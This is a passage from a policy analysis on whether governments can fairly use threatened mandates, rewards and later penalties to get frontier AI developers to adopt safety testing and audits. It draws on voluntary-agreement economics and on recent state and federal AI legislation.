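A target for the whole industry can make the threat more effective. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, model an industry that faces an emissions tax if it misses a target, and find that some firms have an incentive to take part even though others free-ride. For example, if the government will impose the mandate unless six of the ten developers join, and five have joined, the sixth can avoid a $20 million cost by spending $12 million. The other four do best, because they avoid the mandate without running any tests, and they may include the developers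 whose models most need testing.

Firms can also lobby against the mandate. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003), the threat and its probability are outcomes of the model. In the one-developer example above, lobbying that cut the chance of a mandate from 60% to 20% would save the developer an expected $8 million and raise the reward needed to persuade it to join from zero to $8 million.

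A federal mandate on frontier developers is now a credible threat, though its form is uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without her Republican co-author. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. However, CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* notes that President Trump may not want to sign such a bill.

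### Whether a threatened mandate is a penalty

A mandate that would apply to every developer doesn't single out firms that stay out of a reward scheme, but threatening one can still leave those firms below their baseline. Suppose a mandate would cost each developer $20 million, and its probability is 30% without a scheme but 50% if the government launches one and few firms join. A scheme that few firms join then costs each developer an expected $4 million.

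Elhauge's test helps to distinguish warnings from coercive threats by considering what the government would have done if it couldn't make threats. If officials believe a safety test prevents severe harm and would make it compulsory anyway, they are warning developers about a coming law. The threat is coercive if they would pass the law only to punish an industry that refused to volunteer.

Threatening a mandate clearly penalises staying out if the mandate would exempt participants, or if officials direct the threat at a particular firm. Vague threats are also a problem. When the SI Force warned of unspecified consequences for failing to report security incidents, developers couldn't know whether to expect a general law or an investigation of their own company.

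A government that wants to use the threat of a mandate fairly should say in advance what would trigger it, and should measure safety practice rather than membership. A developer that runs the tests without joining would then count towards the target. The mandate should also apply to every firm and give each the same time to comply.

### Rewards first, penalties later

In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen and colleagues (2015) make a theoretical case for starting with rewards and moving to penalties. They study a game in which people decide whether to contribute to a shared benefit, and an institution with a limited budget can reward contributors or punish everyone else. In this game, switching from rewards to penalties once enough people contribute establishes cooperation at a lower cost, and in more situations, than using either alone.

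An institution can give each developer a larger incentive when it spends its budget on the smaller group. Suppose a government has $20 million for incentives for ten developers, and each dollar can fund a dollar of either reward or penalty.

| Developers that already run the tests | Reward for each one that does | Penalty for each one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
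| 5 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 8 | $2.5 million | $10 million |

With two careful developers, rewards give the stronger incentive. With eight, penalties do, and they can stop careful firms from slipping back.

The model is a poor guide to who should pay the penalty, because everyone in it has the same costs. The last two developers may be holding out because the tests don't suit their products. A penalty for not joining would also break the promise of a reward-only scheme. A government can keep the useful part of the sequence by rewarding the tests while assessors learn whether they work, then requiring them by law from every developer they are relevant to. It should stop paying for the tests once they are required.

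If firms expect the work to become compulsory, some will join early to collect the reward for it. Others may stay out because joining and succeeding would show legislators that the tests are affordable and make a mandate more likely. Guaranteeing the reward for several years would give these firms more reason to join.

Voluntary audits could also make compulsory ones easier to introduce by creating a supply of auditors. An earlier version of California's frontier AI bill required audits, but the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. California later dropped the requirement and set up voluntary assessments through SB 813. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects these assessments to be a first step towards more required or expected audits.

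### The case against any mandate

Some critics would object to even a modest minimum duty. Frazier and Thierer argue in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision* that costly rules in a few large states will hold back American AI and impose those states' preferences on everyone else. The trade group CCIA fears that companies will face conflicting state laws. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues the costs could fall most heavily on smaller businesses and lead some services to leave a state.

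This concern is reasonable when states regulate different things in different ways. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But the concern is weaker for the frontier laws. California's and New York's laws share much of their wording, and a developer can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. Small firms fall below the $500 million threshold for the strictest duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* adds that much of California's law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

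The laws also partly address Arbel's worry that a legislature might require the wrong practice, by letting developers choose most of their safety methods. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

A federal law could reduce the number of different rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed writing the three states' approach into federal law and overriding state rules. The FRONTIER Act originally would have stopped states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That would set a national minimum, but it wouldn't give companies the single set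 of rules that CCIA wants.

### The worry that rewards delay a mandate

The opposite objection is that rewards let a government look active while it avoids passing a law. The model in Lyon's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) offers some support for this, because it allows for the possibility that voluntary programmes are weak tools that governments use when political opposition blocks an environmental tax. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong threat of regulation. A reward scheme that makes legislators less willing to act weakens that threat, so firms have less reason to take the scheme seriously.

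But if opposition has blocked the stronger law, a weak programme may still be better than nothing. The recent history of state law is mixed. California required developers to publish safety frameworks a year before it created voluntary assessments, and Illinois passed its audit duty while California was still debating SB 813. But California ended up with a voluntary scheme instead of the audit duty it had considered. That doesn't show that SB 813 caused the change, since the legislature had dropped the duty a year before it passed the scheme.

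The legislature can reduce the risk of delay by writing the next step into the statute that creates the reward. For example, the statute could make the tests compulsory for all developers after three years unless those responsible for 80% of expected harm are running them by then. Since nobody can measure expected harm precisely, a simpler rule might make the tests compulsory if any developer of the most capable models is not running them. Companies could still lobby to repeal the provision, but they would have to persuade the legislature to act rather than just to do nothing.
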